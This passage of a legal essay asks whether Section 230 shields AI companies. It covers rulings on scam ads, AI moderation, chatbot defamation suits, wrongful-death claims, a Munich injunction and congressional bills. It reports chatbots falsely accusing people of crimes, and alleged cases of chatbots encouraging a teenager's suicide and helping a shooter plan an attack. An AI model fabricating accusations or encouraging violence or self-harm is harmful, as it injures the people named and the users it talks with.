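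Seeborg followed *Dyroff* and held that Section 230 barred any claim for harm caused by the content of the ads, because the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' faces and invent their endorsements. He let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, and Meta invoked Section 230 again in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*).

The same judge thus ruled in opposite ways on two schemes of the same kind on the same day, because the plaintiffs made different claims about what the software had done. The two rulings are more useful together than either is alone. Spreading a scammer's ad and writing part of it are separate acts, even if the same company's software does both within a second.

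*Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) applies the same idea to moderation. Jeremy Ryan, an artist who sells non-fungible tokens, sued X, formerly Twitter, for suspending his accounts. X had allegedly used an AI system to select the account for suspension (Morrison Foerster, 2025). X invoked Section 230, and Ryan argued that it did not cover moderation by generative AI. Judge William Orrick rejected that argument on 9 December 2024 and held that Section 230 blocked most of the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024). Crowell adds that Orrick found no authority for Ryan's position and thought the *Moody* majority had not addressed it.

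Orrick's result is easy to defend. Deciding whether to carry someone's posts is a publisher's decision, and Eric Goldman's blog post *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* explains that Orrick treated Ryan's claims for interference with contracts and for the taking of his accounts as challenges to such a decision. AI allegedly made the decision, but the only posts at issue were Ryan's. If X had published an AI-written notice falsely saying it had suspended Ryan for fraud, he could have sued over the notice, and X would have been in much the same position as a chatbot company.

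### Defamation suits over chatbots

The best-known American ruling on chatbot defamation did not involve Section 230. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit about gun regulation. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl soon established that the answer was false and did not publish it.

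Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. OpenAI's motion to dismiss did not rely on Section 230, and neither did the judge, Tracie Cason, when she ruled for the company in May 2025. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. She also found that Walters had no recoverable damages and had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

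The court in *Walters v. OpenAI* therefore did not address who provided the accusation. OpenAI did not need a Section 230 defence, which would have been weak because the complaint did not contain the accusation and Riehl had not suggested it.

*Battle v. Microsoft* would have been a better test. Jeffery Battle, who runs an aerospace education business, sued in 2023 over an AI-assisted answer from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The answer described him accurately and then reported the conviction of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a different man who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Each part was true of one of the men, but the software created a false accusation by joining them. The court in *O'Kroley* avoided this problem because the ellipsis in that case was already in the source. In October 2024, a federal judge in Maryland granted Microsoft's request to send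 the dispute to arbitration. Arbitration is private and creates no precedent, so the case did not settle the question.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two AI companies. His first suit, filed in Delaware in April 2025, alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled that August and agreed to take his advice on political bias in its AI, so no court decided whether Meta had a Section 230 defence. Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false statements by its models, including accusations of sexual assault. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not identified anyone misled by the statements and that he had prompted the statements by misusing tools meant for developers. Both are arguments about defamation law that would apply equally to a human author.

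Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above its search results. The summary allegedly said the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other businesses connected with the solar trade. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary.

Wolf River's suit against Google is the most likely to test the older search rulings, because an AI Overview appears on a results page and links to its sources. As with Hale's invented conviction, Google's defence should depend on whether a linked page accused Wolf River itself or only other companies. If the linked pages accused only other companies, the suit would resemble Battle's.

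### Suits over deaths

Most plaintiffs who sue chatbot companies over deaths do not claim that the chatbot said something false. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on its service, Character.AI. The company moved to dismiss on First Amendment grounds, relying largely on its users' right to receive speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

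Conway's ruling was not based on Section 230. Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against Character Technologies and is a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, told Nolan that the company had not claimed the defence. Furlong took this as "a recognition by some of these companies" that the defence probably does not work for chatbots. His account of the company's defence fits the ruling, but his explanation is a guess by someone on the other side. The company could also have been saving a reasonable argument for later.

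A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter and helped him plan the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no duty to warn anyone and no way of knowing the shooter's plans. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Neither summary mentions Section 230, though a short summary may omit secondary arguments.

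If OpenAI raised a Section 230 defence, it would have a fair argument for public facts that ChatGPT copied from a website, but a weak one for encouragement that ChatGPT wrote for the shooter.

### A German injunction

In 2026, the Munich Regional Court in Germany held that AI Overviews are Google's own statements and granted an injunction against the company (case 26 O 869/26). Wolf River's suit raises the same question.

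The court applied German law, so its decision is not authority on Section 230. It is a useful comparison because European Union law also protects services that store information supplied by their users, and that protection does not cover a company's own statements. But a US judge who classed every Overview as Google's statement would go further than the material contribution test requires, because American courts apply that test item by item.

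### What Congress has tried

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The bill would have allowed civil claims and criminal charges, despite Section 230, when the underlying conduct involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. It would have kept the separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

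Hawley asked the Senate that December to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a full debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed without further action when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its failure shows that one senator opposed the bill, or at least opposed passing it that way, but not that Congress thinks Section 230 already covers chatbots. Courts also give little weight to bills that Congress did not pass.

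The bill's phrase "use or provision" covered more than AI-written text. In Ryan's suit against X, for example, X's conduct allegedly involved the use of AI, so the bill would have removed the protection under which X won. X would have had to rely on the narrower protection for good-faith removals, and Ryan could have disputed its good faith. A bill limited to content generated by the service's own AI would not have changed the result in *Ryan*. It would also have changed the law less if Volokh and the statute's two sponsors are right that Section 230 does not protect such content now.

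Later proposals have mostly taken other approaches. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm caused by defects. In October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead give developers some immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers disclose enough about those systems.

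A company sued under a new federal statute could still try to invoke Section 230 unless Congress provided otherwise. The defence would be weakest where the chatbot composed the harmful words, and these bills would apply mostly to those cases.

Other proposals would end Section 230 entirely. Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in December 2025 to repeal it after a delay, and Senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar provision in a draft of a broad federal AI law in 2026. Repeal would make the "development" test irrelevant for both chatbots and message boards. It would also expose the company that hosts the false post about the dentist to the old rules on publishers and distributors, which seems a major drawback to accept to settle a question about AI.

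### Why AI companies have seldom relied on Section 230

Meta invoked Section 230 over ads that scammers had commissioned, and X invoked it over moderation of a user's account. But OpenAI and Character Technologies did not use it as a ground for dismissal in early suits over their chatbots. Any explanation for this is inference, since companies rarely say why they left out a defence. The omission is also not final, because a company can leave an affirmative defence out of a motion to dismiss and still list it in its formal answer.

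The simplest explanation is that the defence fits ads and moderation better than chatbot output. In *Forrest* and *Bouck*, a scammer had at least supplied the scheme, and in *Ryan* the user had written the posts. In *Walters*, OpenAI could not point to anyone else who had supplied the accusation of embezzlement. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, told Nolan that, on the statute's text alone, AI platforms should not be protected because their own code generates the content. But he also thought courts might extend the rulings on content-neutral algorithms to chatbots, so a company would have little reason to consider the argument hopeless.

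The companies also had other arguments that worked. OpenAI won *Walters* on ordinary defamation law, and Microsoft used an arbitration clause to take Battle's claim out of court. A defendant with a strong argument about fault or damages gains little by adding a doubtful argument that it didn't create the text.

Companies may also want to avoid a bad precedent. Google and Meta depend on Section 230 for search results and social media posts, and a ruling against them on AI summaries could include broad language about software that "transforms" content. Settling a chatbot suit would hurt them less than losing that argument on appeal. This would explain why Meta settled with Starbuck, but so would legal costs and bad publicity. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

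To prove the defence by tracing an accusation to its source, a chatbot company might also have to give the plaintiff unwelcome access to its training data, instructions and search records. *Forrest* illustrates the risk, because Meta's Section 230 defence made its ad records central to the case and its failure to keep them led to the sanctions. Crowell advises companies to label AI output and to document their safeguards so that they can show an answer derives from what users wrote. A company that has done this for a system that quotes or summarises reviews would have a much better reason to raise Section 230 than OpenAI had in *Walters*.
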